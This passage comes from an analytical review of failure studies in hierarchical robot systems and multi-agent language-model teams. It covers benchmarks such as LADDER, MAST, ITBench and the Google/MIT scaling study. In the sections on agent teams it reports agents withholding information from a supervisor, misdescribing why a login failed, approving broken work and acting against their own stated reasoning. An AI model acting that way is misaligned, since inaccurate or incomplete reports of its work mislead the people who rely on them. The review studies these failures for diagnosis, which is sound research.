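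This mismatch is within the planning level, between the predictor and the search. The predictor was fairly accurate on movements like those it had learned from, but the search relied on it to be accurate everywhere. Keeping the search close to recorded movements raised success by ten points without retraining the predictor or the lower level.

Following one fixed list of subgoals in order helped further at 50 steps. At 75 steps it did worse than frequent replanning (22.0% against 32.7%), because an early error in a fixed list is never corrected. The 11.3-point gain over the single-level planner at 50 steps is about as large as the margin of error for this number of episodes, and each figure is the best from a sweep of settings.

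Adding a poor upper level also lowered the success rate in HeLM. Kim and colleagues tested the same learned policy with different upper levels on LIBERO-Mem, a simulated benchmark of tasks that require memory, with 20 trials on each of ten tasks. The policy alone succeeded in 36.5% of trials. Adding an upper model without memory reduced this to 12.0%, because the model repeatedly failed to track which steps were complete. With HeLM's trained upper model and its written memory, the policy succeeded in 58.5% of trials.

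### Checking whether a subgoal is done

*LADDER* covers the opposite case, in which better planning helps only a little. Each of its 145 tasks requires one to ten subgoals, and each subgoal is to pick up one object and put it somewhere. Longer tasks usually extend shorter ones in the same scene. Each system ran 2,024 simulated episodes. The table shows the results of changing only the level above the learned policies.

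| What the upper level does | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the policy receives the whole instruction | 11.0% |
| Sends one subgoal at a time, on a timer | 18.4% |
| Sends the next subgoal when the gripper opens | 21.7% |
| Also checks the camera image, and retries if necessary | 25.0% |
| Uses the true subgoals and the simulator's own record of what is done | 29.6% |

Adding an orchestrator, as in the later rows, repairs a mismatch between the policy's training and its instructions. The policy had learned from demonstrations with one goal, but the longer tasks gave it instructions with two. Alone, it completed 85.4% of tasks with one subgoal but 26.9% of tasks with two, when about 73% would be expected if each subgoal went equally well. When the orchestrator split the instruction and checked the results, success on two subgoals rose to 58.4%. This is close to the 64% that would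 be expected from the 80.2% success rate with this orchestrator on single subgoals.

At five subgoals, the same calculation predicts a 33% completion rate, but the orchestrator with camera checks reached only 8.3%. With true subgoals and perfect checks, the rate was still only 11.1%, so better planning alone would not have raised it to 33%. Longer tasks have more crowded scenes, and an arm can knock off an object it placed earlier. Retries also leave less time for later subgoals.

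Without the camera check, the orchestrator that waited for the gripper lost 32.6% of subgoals by moving on too early and never returning to them. The check was meant to prevent this error and cut the share to 3.4%, but the share of subgoals lost for any reason fell only from about 55% to 53%. In one group of tasks, the two orchestrators that kept retrying unfinished subgoals used so much time on earlier subgoals that, on average, they left 39% of subgoals unattempted.

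Part of this shift comes from the way *LADDER* assigns causes. If the policy drops a carrot and the orchestrator moves on, *LADDER* counts the failure as an orchestrator mistake, because the orchestrator's decision made it final. Once the orchestrator retries, the same poor grip counts against the policy or uses up the time for a later subgoal. Both levels contributed to the original failure, and repairing the orchestrator exposed the policy's weakness.

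The check for whether a subgoal was complete also made mistakes. Over 23,145 uses, 88.6% of the subgoals it marked complete were complete, but it detected only 61.8% of all completed subgoals. When it missed one, the robot could keep working on something it had already done. Teams of language-model agents use similar checks on one another's work.

Replacing the lower level made a larger difference. PSP-Agent and the orchestrator with camera checks use the same vision-language model, but PSP-Agent calls ready-made motions, such as picking and placing, instead of a learned policy. It completed 40.1% of tasks, more than the learned policies did with perfect supervision, even though it lost 16.2% of its subgoals by wrongly marking them complete. That share was almost five times that of the orchestrator with camera checks. GPT-Policy, in which GPT-6 Astra chooses each movement, completed 62.0%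 of tasks but cost about $4 per episode, compared with $0.13 for PSP-Agent.

According to these results, motor skill is the main limit for the robots with learned policies. One of the four combinations needed for a full substitution test is missing, because nobody ran PSP-Agent's motions with true subgoals and perfect checks. The comparison of lower levels is also confounded, because PSP-Agent and GPT-Policy received exact depth images from the simulator. Three of the systems ranked in the same order on real arms as in simulation, in a smaller comparison with 12 episodes per task for each system.

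### Early failures hide later ones

Mind2Act World and HeLM appear to disagree about which level fails most. Huang and colleagues diagnosed the failed episodes of three systems and found that physical execution was the largest group for all three:

- 55.3% of failures for GPT-6 Astra, which directed a motion planner
- 41.4% for G0.5, a learned policy without a separate planner
- 37.2% for InternW0, which also has no separate planner

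Failures to use one step's result in choosing the next made up only 6% to 11%. In HeLM, by contrast, 64.1% of failures came from the upper model misjudging whether an event had happened, 31.2% from low-level execution, and 4.7% from doing subtasks in the wrong order.

The tasks explain much of the difference. HeLM's real arm pressed buttons, wiped windows and opened drawers, and Kim and colleagues had trained its policy on 150 to 200 demonstrations per task. The hard part was remembering what the robot had already done. Most of the detection errors were false alarms, in which the upper model recorded an event that had not happened. The system could not correct these records afterwards. Mind2Act World, by contrast, includes stacking, carrying a tray and placing dominoes, where small errors in hand movement matter.

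Shares of failures also don't show how often each system fails. GPT-6 Astra failed in 589 of 900 episodes, so execution errors ended about 36% of all its episodes. On single-instruction tasks, HeLM failed in about 19% of trials. If the same breakdown holds for those tasks, low-level errors ended only about 6% of the trials.

Mind2Act World counts only the first unrecoverable error in each episode, so its results don't show how well a system would have handled the steps after an early failure. For example, 299 of G0.5's 300 attempts to remove, clean and restore a whiteboard ended before it had lifted the board, and GPT-6 Astra failed all 30 of its tray-carrying episodes during the lift.

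Suppose a robot loses its grip early in 60 of 100 episodes, and a planning error ends half of the remaining 40. Better fingers then reduce the lost grips to 10, while the planner stays the same. If planning errors still end half of the remaining episodes, they now end 45 episodes instead of 20.

| | Lost grips | Planning errors | Successes | Planning errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
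| Old fingers | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| New fingers | 10 | 45 | 45 | 82% |

Planning now looks like the main problem, although it was just as unreliable before. A fairer measure is the share of episodes reaching a stage that go on to pass it. For planning, this is 50% in both rows. Huang and colleagues intend to report this measure in future work.

Their benchmark also provides weak evidence of a mismatch between the levels. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.7% of episodes that mainly tested memory and reasoning, 39.0% of those that mainly tested execution, and only 12.0% of those that combined the two. The evidence is weak because the combined tasks are different tasks and much longer. Their demonstrations last 100 seconds on average, against 59 for reasoning and 24 for execution, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length from that of combination. They plan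 to supply the correct task state, scripted motor skills, or both, which would come close to the four-cell test.

### Who is to blame for a subgoal that is too hard

GPT-6 Astra chose to stop in 460 of its 900 episodes in Mind2Act World, and only one of these episodes succeeded. The largest group of these failures, 289 episodes, began with an execution error, and the agent often stopped after the motion planner rejected the position it had requested. In 264 of the failed episodes, the agent had used at most 100 of its 150 permitted decisions.

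A refusal of this kind could have several causes. The agent may have asked for a position that the arm cannot reach, in which case a better high-level planner would help. The motion planner may have missed a route to a reachable position. Or the agent may have given up when a slightly different request would have worked. A label such as "execution error" does not distinguish between these cases, and a trial might succeed with an improvement to either level.

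The same question applies to TiPToP, another system in *LADDER*. Its vision-language model turns the instruction into formal goals, and a conventional planner then looks for a sequence of movements that satisfies them. The planner found no solution for 5.2% of subgoals in tasks with one subgoal and for 74.0% in tasks with five. TiPToP's developers could look for a stronger planner or give the existing one fewer goals at a time.

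VINE shows that changing the planner alone can prevent some motor failures. Park and colleagues collected 450 demonstrations of inserting plugs into a power strip and 240 of packing a drawer, and kept the failed attempts. They used the failures only to teach the planner how likely each subgoal was to succeed, and trained the motor controller on successful attempts alone. In simulation, adding the failure data raised average success from 50.0% to 61.1% on plugs and from 66.3% to 75.2% on drawers.

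In the drawer task, a can sometimes stands so close to the handle that the robot often fails if it leaves the can there and does better if it moves the can first. The planner learned to estimate which of these plans would work. A more skilful policy might have managed with the can in place, so engineers could fix the failure by improving either the planner or the policy. Whether the failure counts as a component fault again depends on the policy's specification. Park and colleagues also tried GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as planners above the same lower level. These general models scored at best 52.2% on plugs and 68.3% on drawers, lower than the planner that had learned from this robot's own failures.

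### Commands that the controller reads differently

A robot can also fail when both levels are good enough but treat the same command differently. Suppose a policy learned to send five commands a second, each moving the hand two centimetres, so the hand moves at 10 centimetres a second. Engineers then connect it to a controller that carries out 15 commands a second. If the commands keep arriving fast enough, the hand moves at 30 centimetres a second and knocks over a cup. Every command has a valid format, and the controller executes each one correctly. An adapter that divides each movement by three would restore the intended speed without changing either level.

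*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what remains to be done when a model moves to a new robot, treats mismatches between layers as a separate group of failures. The group includes policies whose output does not suit the controller's rate or the decoder that turns the output into movements. Even when the formats match, the same instruction to move the hand slightly forward can make one robot press harder than another. This may not matter for a simple task, but it can cause slipping or excessive force when contact is important. A tracking guarantee, which limits how far the motion can stray from the command, would rule out some of these failures.

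The survey reports no experiment that changed only the rate or the format, so it doesn't show how common these failures are. A comparison in *LADDER* comes close to measuring one. On the tasks for one of its robots, *LADDER* tested an upper level that had true subgoals and perfect checks. This upper level set a subgoal aside if it was unfinished after 600 steps and returned to it later, unless the task prescribed an order. That limit suited a policy called π0.5, which completed 34.4% of tasks. Another policy, Cosmos-3, needs more steps per subgoal and completed 22.2% with the same limit. It completed 25.6% under an ordinary planner, which had neither true subgoals nor perfect checks, but the difference between its two scores could be chance because each rests on 352 episodes. Cosmos-3 was also the weaker policy when it worked alone, so the time limit explains at most part of why it scored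 lower than π0.5.

Simulated benchmarks can hide timing mismatches. Both *LADDER* and Mind2Act World stop the simulated clock while a model computes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of episodes of a task that requires pressing a button while its light is on. At the hardest level, the agent has 2.6 seconds to press the button, but its calls on execution tasks like this one took 9.2 seconds on average. On a real robot, the light would usually have changed before the agent answered. The agent would have chosen the right button and the arm would have pressed it correctly, but too late. HeLM uses a real arm, so time keeps passing while its models compute. Kim and colleagues warn that HeLM's upper model may miss an event that begins and ends within one action chunk.

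Interface failures are also difficult to recognise afterwards. Three researchers on the survey independently sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by which part still needed the most work on a new robot. All three agreed on only ten, and most of their disagreements were about whether the work lay in matching the policy to the controller or in the physical contact that follows. On video, a cup that slips because the hand arrived too fast may look just like one that slips because the grip was weak. An investigator needs to know how often the policy sent commands and what each command meant to tell the two apart. Domae and colleagues found that robot datasets still vary considerably in how much detail they record about this.

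## What 1,642 records of language-model teams show

Teams of language-model agents mostly exchange ordinary prose, so investigators rely mainly on the trace, the full record of a run's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. They can't look for a wrong command rate or unit, as they could with a robot arm. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,642 traces and identified 14 failure modes, which they organised into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They concluded that many failures come from how designers organise the agents rather than from the limits of individual agents. Their data only partly support this conclusion, and later single-agent experiments show that it depends heavily on which models and designs are compared.

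### From 150 traces to 14 failure modes

The traces come from seven open-source frameworks for running several agents together. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. HyperAgent has a planner that directs agents to search, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app. AG2 is a toolkit for conversations between agents, and the researchers used it mostly for maths problems. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose assistants.

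The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. These rates aren't comparable because the frameworks worked on different benchmarks. The study also used old models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, several generations before GPT-6 Astra, which directed robots in Mind2Act World.

To find the failure modes, six experts read 150 traces from five of the frameworks, averaging over 15,000 lines per trace. This took each expert more than 20 hours. The experts began without a list of categories, labelled whatever went wrong, and compared their labels until further traces produced nothing new. Three annotators then labelled five traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, with new traces each time.

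Cemri and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, but the annotators had just revised the definitions together. Kappa was 0.79 on two frameworks that were not used in writing the definitions.

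OpenAI's o1 language model labelled the full collection. It matched the human experts on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which would be about 74% here since most failure modes are absent from most traces. The model missed 23% of the labels the experts gave, and about 17% of its own labels were ones the experts had not given, so small differences between the shares below mean little.

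| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | | **44.2%** |
| Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| Loss of conversation history | An agent reverts to an earlier state | 2.8% |
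| Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| **Misalignment between agents** | | **32.3%** |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned | 13.2% |
| Task derailment | The work drifts from the goal | 7.4% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when information is missing | 6.8% |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
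| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards useful advice | 1.9% |
| Information withholding | An agent keeps back what another needs | 0.85% |
| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| Incorrect verification | A check approves a wrong result | 9.1% |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks properly | 8.2% |
| Premature termination | The work stops too early | 6.2% |

"Misalignment" here means poor coordination and doesn't imply that any model has the wrong goals. The percentages are shares of all recorded mistakes. One run can contain several mistakes, and successful runs contain them too.

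The shares also depend on which systems the researchers sampled. ChatDev and MetaGPT supplied nearly half of the traces, and AG2 more than a third. In a balanced sample of 30 traces per framework, the shares of the three categories changed little, to 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. A different architecture could change them more. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a taxonomy for agents that each keep a private record of their work. It has no counterpart for step repetition, loss of conversation history or conversation reset, on the grounds that all three presuppose a shared process. These three account for 20.7% of the mistakes in MAST.

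### The phone agent that kept back a login format

One AppWorld trace contains an example of information withholding. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in to the phone app and gave it the user's email address and password. The phone agent opened the app's documentation, which described the username as the account's phone number. It tried the email address anyway, and the app rejected the login. The phone agent then told the supervisor that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right username and password. It did not mention that the username had to be a phone number, and the supervisor did not ask. The logins kept failing, and the agents did not complete the task.

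The supervisor had the user's contact details and the phone agent had seen the required format, so together they had the information they needed. Several repairs would probably have worked, though nobody reran the trace to test them. A more careful phone agent would have noticed that it had been given an email address instead of a phone number, and a more careful supervisor would have asked what kind of username the app wanted. The framework's designers could also have required every error report to quote the relevant line of the documentation, which would have changed only the interface.

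By the definitions used so far, this looks more like a component fault than a mismatch. The agents for individual apps were instructed to ask the supervisor for clarification whenever necessary, and this one had read the fact it needed to ask about. The MAST label describes what happened between the agents but doesn't show whose job it was to prevent it. Cemri and colleagues warn that similar behaviour, such as missing information, can have different root causes.

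A trace from AG2 is a better example of a mismatch, although it illustrates a mode in the system design category. A maths problem about gift bows left out the numbers needed to solve it, and the assistant correctly said so. The other agent kept sending the same message, telling the assistant to continue and to put its final answer in a box, a formatting command that marks the result. The original instructions didn't specify what to box when a problem had no answer, so the assistant had no agreed way to end the conversation with a correct reply. When the researchers later rewrote the instructions, they told the assistant to box the word "None" if data were missing.

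### Reorganising the team with the same model

To test their conclusion, Cemri and colleagues changed how ChatDev's agents worked together but kept the underlying model fixed. They used 32 small programming tasks, such as a two-player chess game or a body-mass calculator.

The first change rewrote the agents' role instructions. In the original system, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed, so the new instructions let only the superior agent end it. They also required the tester to look for edge cases. Success rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. The second change turned the workflow from a one-way sequence into a loop, which ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews, or after a maximum number of rounds. With this change, success reached 40.6%, 15.6 percentage points above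 the original.

On 32 tasks, these gains are three and five extra working programs. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin on the larger gain would be about 23 points either way, so chance could account for all of it. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, the original system already scored 89.6%, and the two changes raised this to 90.3% and 91.5%.

The researchers' experiment with AG2 was larger, with 200 maths word problems and six repetitions:

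| Setup | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair of agents | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Same pair, rewritten instructions | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three specialised agents | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The rewritten instructions, which included the boxed "None" and a section on checking the answer, helped both models. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier helped GPT-4o, but the small gain with GPT-4 was not statistically significant. The two models did equally well in the original setup, so testing the models alone would not have shown which one suited the new team.

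Even the best version of ChatDev failed on 19 of the 32 tasks, which were easy and had many solutions available online. ChatDev's checks were often superficial. In one run, the reviewing agents approved a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues conclude that isolated fixes aren't enough and conjecture that better models won't be enough either. The experiments show that organisation can matter when the model stays the same, at least for AG2, but testing whether it matters more than the model would require changing the model as well.

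### How many of these failures happen between agents

The largest item under misalignment between agents is reasoning-action mismatch, but its definition involves only one agent, whose actions don't match its own reasoning. It accounts for 13.2 of the category's 32.3 percentage points. Without it, the share of mistakes between agents falls to about 19%.

The strongest evidence that reasoning-action mismatch doesn't need a team comes from a later study of an agent that worked alone with its tools. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) used MAST to classify the agent's failures. They found the mismatch in 94% of the traces from one model and 31% of those from another. An agent would describe a sensible next step and then run an unrelated or redundant command.

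The original classification has some support, since the example that Cemri and colleagues give for this mode involves two agents. HyperAgent's navigator worked out how to fix a bug but sent the planner only a description of the relevant code. However, a reader could equally file that example under information withholding, and the published figures don't separate such cases from those that occur within one agent.

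Other modes in the category are also ambiguous. For example, an agent can drift from its task with no other agent present. Only withholding information and ignoring another agent's input require a second agent by definition, and these two modes make up less than 3% of the mistakes. But the endless request to continue in AG2, which was a failure between two agents, counts towards system design. The category shares therefore can't be used to estimate how often components fail and how often they fail to fit together.

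### Changing the model and the framework

The appendices to *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* contain a better test. The researchers ran 100 programming tasks in both ChatDev and MetaGPT with several models, and o1 recorded the mistakes. Adding up its labels gives these totals:

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 264 | 162 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 293 | 213 |
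| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 801 | 580 |

Moving from ChatDev to MetaGPT cut the number of mistakes by 27% to 39%, depending on the model. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen raised it by 11% in ChatDev and 31% in MetaGPT, so the framework mattered more than the choice between these two models. But replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller CodeLlama roughly tripled the mistakes in either framework, a far larger effect than changing the framework had. Whether the framework or the model matters more thus depends on how different the models are.

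These totals count mistakes, and a run with more mistakes doesn't always fail. The frameworks also produced different kinds of mistakes. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had far fewer system design and coordination problems than ChatDev but more verification mistakes (77 against 30), so weaker checking offset part of the improvement.

### One agent, three models

Sebin and colleagues went further in changing the model, while keeping the agent's design the same. They analysed 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose failures in cloud software. The score is mean recall, the average share of the true causes that the agent found.

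| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

The best model found six times as many causes as the weakest. Each model worked alone, so coordination between agents can't explain the gap. The models also failed in different ways. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the conversation in 24% of its traces and Gemini 3 Flash in none, but Gemini more often named a cause without checking it properly.

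It is harder to tell from these results which mistakes cause a run to fail. The write-up calls incorrect verification a fatal flaw and the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but later lists it among the mistakes from which an agent can recover. Both statements could be true. Incorrect verification was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. In an invented example, 75 of 100 runs succeed, and 30 of those (40%) contain the mistake. If the mistake is 52% more common among the 25 failures, about 15 of them contain it. Two thirds of the runs with the mistake would then succeed, even though it predicts failure. Whether the mistake is fatal or recoverable still matters in practice, because a team with a limited budget would fix a fatal flaw first.

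The original MAST data provide no stronger evidence on this point. Cemri and colleagues call not knowing when to stop a critical fault because it appears almost only in failed runs, but for ChatDev, their percentages correspond to just 2 of 20 failed runs and none of 10 successful ones.

### The same models in a better design

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), another IBM paper, shows that a change of design could nearly remove the gap, although the ITBench results seem to show that the model was the problem. Jha, Arora and colleagues ran the same models on 35 ITBench scenarios in two designs, three times each.

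In the first design, called ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls and chooses what to examine next. In the second, EoG (Explanations over Graphs), an ordinary program stores a map of which services depend on which, chooses a service, and collects its logs and measurements. The model only classifies that service as healthy, the origin of the trouble, or a symptom of trouble elsewhere. If a service's classification changes, the program has the model reassess the neighbouring services.

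Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a database that runs out of memory during a flash sale. The model first classifies the memory error as the cause, a diagnosis that would lead an engineer to restart the database. On a second look, it finds that requests to the database have risen by 30% and reclassifies the error as a symptom. The program then has the model trace the problem back from service to service until it reaches the front end, where the sale began.

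The table shows the average share of true causes found in at least two of the three runs.

| Model | ReAct | EoG |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 94.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7% | 88.6% |

The gap between the best and worst model shrank from almost 69 points to less than 6. GPT-5.1 did worse than Kimi K2 in the first design and equally well in the second, so its low score with ReAct was not because it couldn't judge the evidence.

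The four-cell calculation introduced with the robot's planner and controller applies here. For GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash, the percentages correspond to 2 and 26 of the 35 scenarios under ReAct, and to 31 and 33 under EoG. Starting from the weak model in the first design, a better model adds 24 scenarios, a better design adds 29, and both together add 31. If neither change ever spoils a scenario that used to succeed, the overlap is at least

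$$24 + 29 - 31 = 22$$

Either change alone would have fixed at least 22 of the 35 scenarios. As with the Tempe crash, the test does not identify a single cause.

The design matters because the program does work that the models did badly. When Jha and colleagues put the EoG procedure in a ReAct agent's instructions, without the program to run it, GPT-5.1 found 2.9% of causes in most runs, and Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 found none. The models could classify one service at a time but could not also keep track of the whole investigation.

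However, the second design changed more than who does the bookkeeping. It also includes prompts with expert rules for each phase of a diagnosis, and GPT-OSS-120B processed over seven times as much text with it as with ReAct. The extra text doesn't fully explain the improvement, since Gemini processed less and still improved. Without the messages between neighbouring services, GPT-OSS-120B still found 74.3% of causes, so most of its gain came from the rest of the design.

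### Debates that end on the wrong answer

Agents in a debate have a simpler job than those in ChatDev. They all answer the same question, read one another's answers and explanations, and revise their own. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in subjects from medicine to programming, with teams of mostly three to seven agents. They studied the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

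In 94.9% of these, a language model that labelled the traces found a failure to recover from an error, and in 83.4% it found a flawed consensus. Poor sharing of information appeared in only 29 debates, partly because the format automatically shows every agent the others' answers. The agents still made poor use of those answers.

The figure of 94.9% is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends on a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover from some error. Pitre and colleagues therefore also labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but premature consensus appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones. The researchers infer that successful teams also make mistakes but recover from them.

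One weakness of that comparison is that the model labelling the successful debates didn't know how they had ended, whereas the instructions for labelling the failed debates presupposed a failure. In a separate experiment, a model labelled 152 pairs of debates without knowing their outcomes. Each pair consisted of two debates on the same question, one that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer. Premature consensus was about equally common in both groups. Much of the difference between 20% and 71% may therefore come from the labelling or from harder questions in the failed debates.

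The answers themselves are firmer evidence because they need no such labels. Across six of the subjects, the initial majority was wrong in about 61% of debates, and a third of these still ended with the right answer. When the majority was right at first, about 9% of debates ended wrong. Discussion helped on balance, but it usually left a wrong majority in place. In teams of seven, a correct minority lost in 17.7% of debates, compared with 11.4% in teams of three.

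Pitre and colleagues also compared setups that differed in only one respect, on the same questions. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor made the teams switch answers less often but did not make them fail less. Access to relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The models and the form of the debate stayed the same, so many of these teams had failed because they needed information that no member could supply.

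## Changing only the coordination: Google and MIT's 260 configurations

In the comparisons so far, changing a team's design usually also changed its prompts, tools or information. Researchers at Google and MIT tried to isolate the effect of coordination by keeping the models, tools, prompts and computing budget the same and changing only how the agents were connected. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarised an early version of the study with 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, a team structure and a benchmark. The current version has 260 configurations, covering six benchmarks and three model families (OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude). All the models date from before 2026.

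### Five routes for one question

Suppose a finance question needs three pieces of research: recent news and regulation, a company's official filings, and the effect on its operations. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) points to this division of work in the study's own traces. The question takes a different route through each structure. A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response.

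| Structure | How the question moves | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does all the research in sequence and answers | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work without contact, and a final step combines their answers | 11.4 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the parts, checks the results and combines them, in up to five rounds | 27.7 |
| Decentralised | Three agents exchange findings in three rounds of debate and settle on an answer | 26.1 |
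| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, who also message one another | 44.3 |

The researchers report that every structure had the same budget of reasoning text, averaging 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per task. That is about 670 tokens per turn over 7.2 turns, but only about 110 over the hybrid team's 44.3 turns. On a fixed budget, coordination therefore leaves the agents less text for the task.

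The budgets were probably not equal. The settings allow a single agent 10 steps and a centralised team up to 45 (three agents, three steps each, five rounds). Judging by the figures for successes per 1,000 tokens, centralised teams also used about three times as many tokens as single agents. Extra computation would make the teams' losses even more striking, but it may also explain some of their gains.

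### Where teams helped and where they hurt

The largest gain was on Finance Agent, a set of questions for financial analysts, and the largest loss was on PlanCraft, in which an agent has to craft an item in Minecraft. The table shows success rates averaged over the models.

| Structure | Finance Agent | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% |
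| Centralised | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% |

The study reports these results as relative changes, +80.8% for centralised teams on Finance Agent and -70.0% for independent teams on PlanCraft. In percentage points, the gain is 28 and the loss is 40.

The researchers explain the difference by how well each task divides. Three agents can study news, filings and operations at the same time. In PlanCraft, each step uses up materials, so an agent planning the second step needs exact information about what the first one left. Banu illustrates the overhead with an invented example in which one agent fixes a software bug in three steps of 100 tokens each. If three agents take one step each, the two handoffs add 45 tokens apiece, for writing the message and working out what it left out. The total rises from 300 tokens to 390, and the receiving agent may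 still lack information the sender had.

The effects were mostly smaller on the other two original benchmarks. Teams scored from 11% worse to 6% better than a single agent on WorkBench (office tasks), and from 35% worse to 9% better on BrowseComp-Plus (web research).

It is hard to blame either the models or the team structure alone, because the same models in the same decentralised structure gained 26 points on one benchmark and lost almost 24 on PlanCraft. The PlanCraft failure came from using a structure that divides work on a task that can't be divided.

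The study also sorted errors by kind. Centralised teams left out needed context less often than single agents (8.3%, against 15.8% to 25.2%) and contradicted themselves less. But teams made errors that a single agent can't make, such as misreading a message or claiming the same subtask twice. The rate of such errors was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised ones and 12.4% in hybrid ones, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

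### The 45% threshold

According to the study, adding agents helps less as the single agent improves, and tends to hurt performance once the single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%. PlanCraft, where a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, fits this rule. WorkBench fits it less well, because decentralised teams still did slightly better than a single agent there (66.4% against 62.9%).

The two benchmarks added in the current version, SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), appear to support the threshold strongly. At least one of the four team structures beat the single agent in all nine pairings of a model and a benchmark where the single agent scored below 45%, but in only one of the eight where it scored above 45%.

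Chance could produce part of this pattern. Each score is based on only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and the single agent is compared with the best of four teams. Even if coordination has no effect, a single agent that scored low through bad luck will probably fall behind at least one of the four, while one that scored high through good luck will more often stay ahead.

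The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than the researchers suggest. They call the threshold their most robust finding because the single agent's score remained significant (p = 0.004) in a test that allows for correlation between results from the same benchmark. But that result mainly shows that tasks one agent does well on are easier for teams too. The threshold comes from a different term, which combines the single agent's score with the number of agents and was not significant in the same test (p = 0.105).

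If the threshold is real, teams of agents will help with fewer of today's tasks as models improve, because adding agents no longer helps once a single model scores above 45% on a task. Kim and Liu nevertheless expect smarter models to speed up the adoption of multi-agent systems, provided the structure is right. Both could happen if better models lead people to attempt harder tasks.

The study's warnings about large teams depend on how the agents share information. It extrapolates from teams of up to four agents to estimate that a team of ten would take about 157 turns. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tests a design called ScaleMAS, in which agents publish findings in a shared datastore and never wait for one another. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, ScaleMAS kept improving up to 128 agents. Its developers attribute the poor returns of other large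 teams to agents reading unlimited amounts of one another's output. When they added an agent that failed at every step, the group did about as well as the healthy agents did without it.

### Weak orchestrators and weak subagents

The researchers also mixed strong and weak models within a team, as a substitution test on the orchestrator and its subagents. They conclude that the subagents' ability matters more than the orchestrator's. The table gives success rates for centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus.

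| Model family | All strong | Weak orchestrator | Weak subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Gemini | 37% | 23% | 18% |
| Claude | 43% | 42% | 37% |

The order is the same in all three families, but the last two columns differ by only two to five points. With about 100 tasks per team, chance could easily account for these differences. For GPT and Gemini, using a weak model in either position had a larger effect, lowering performance by at least 13 points. Claude's weaker orchestrator did almost no harm, but the Claude figures are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 32% for the all-strong team.

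### What the formula can predict

The researchers fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages. They tested it by cross-validation, which means fitting it to some of the configurations and predicting the rest. The result was an R-squared of 0.373, defined as

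$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

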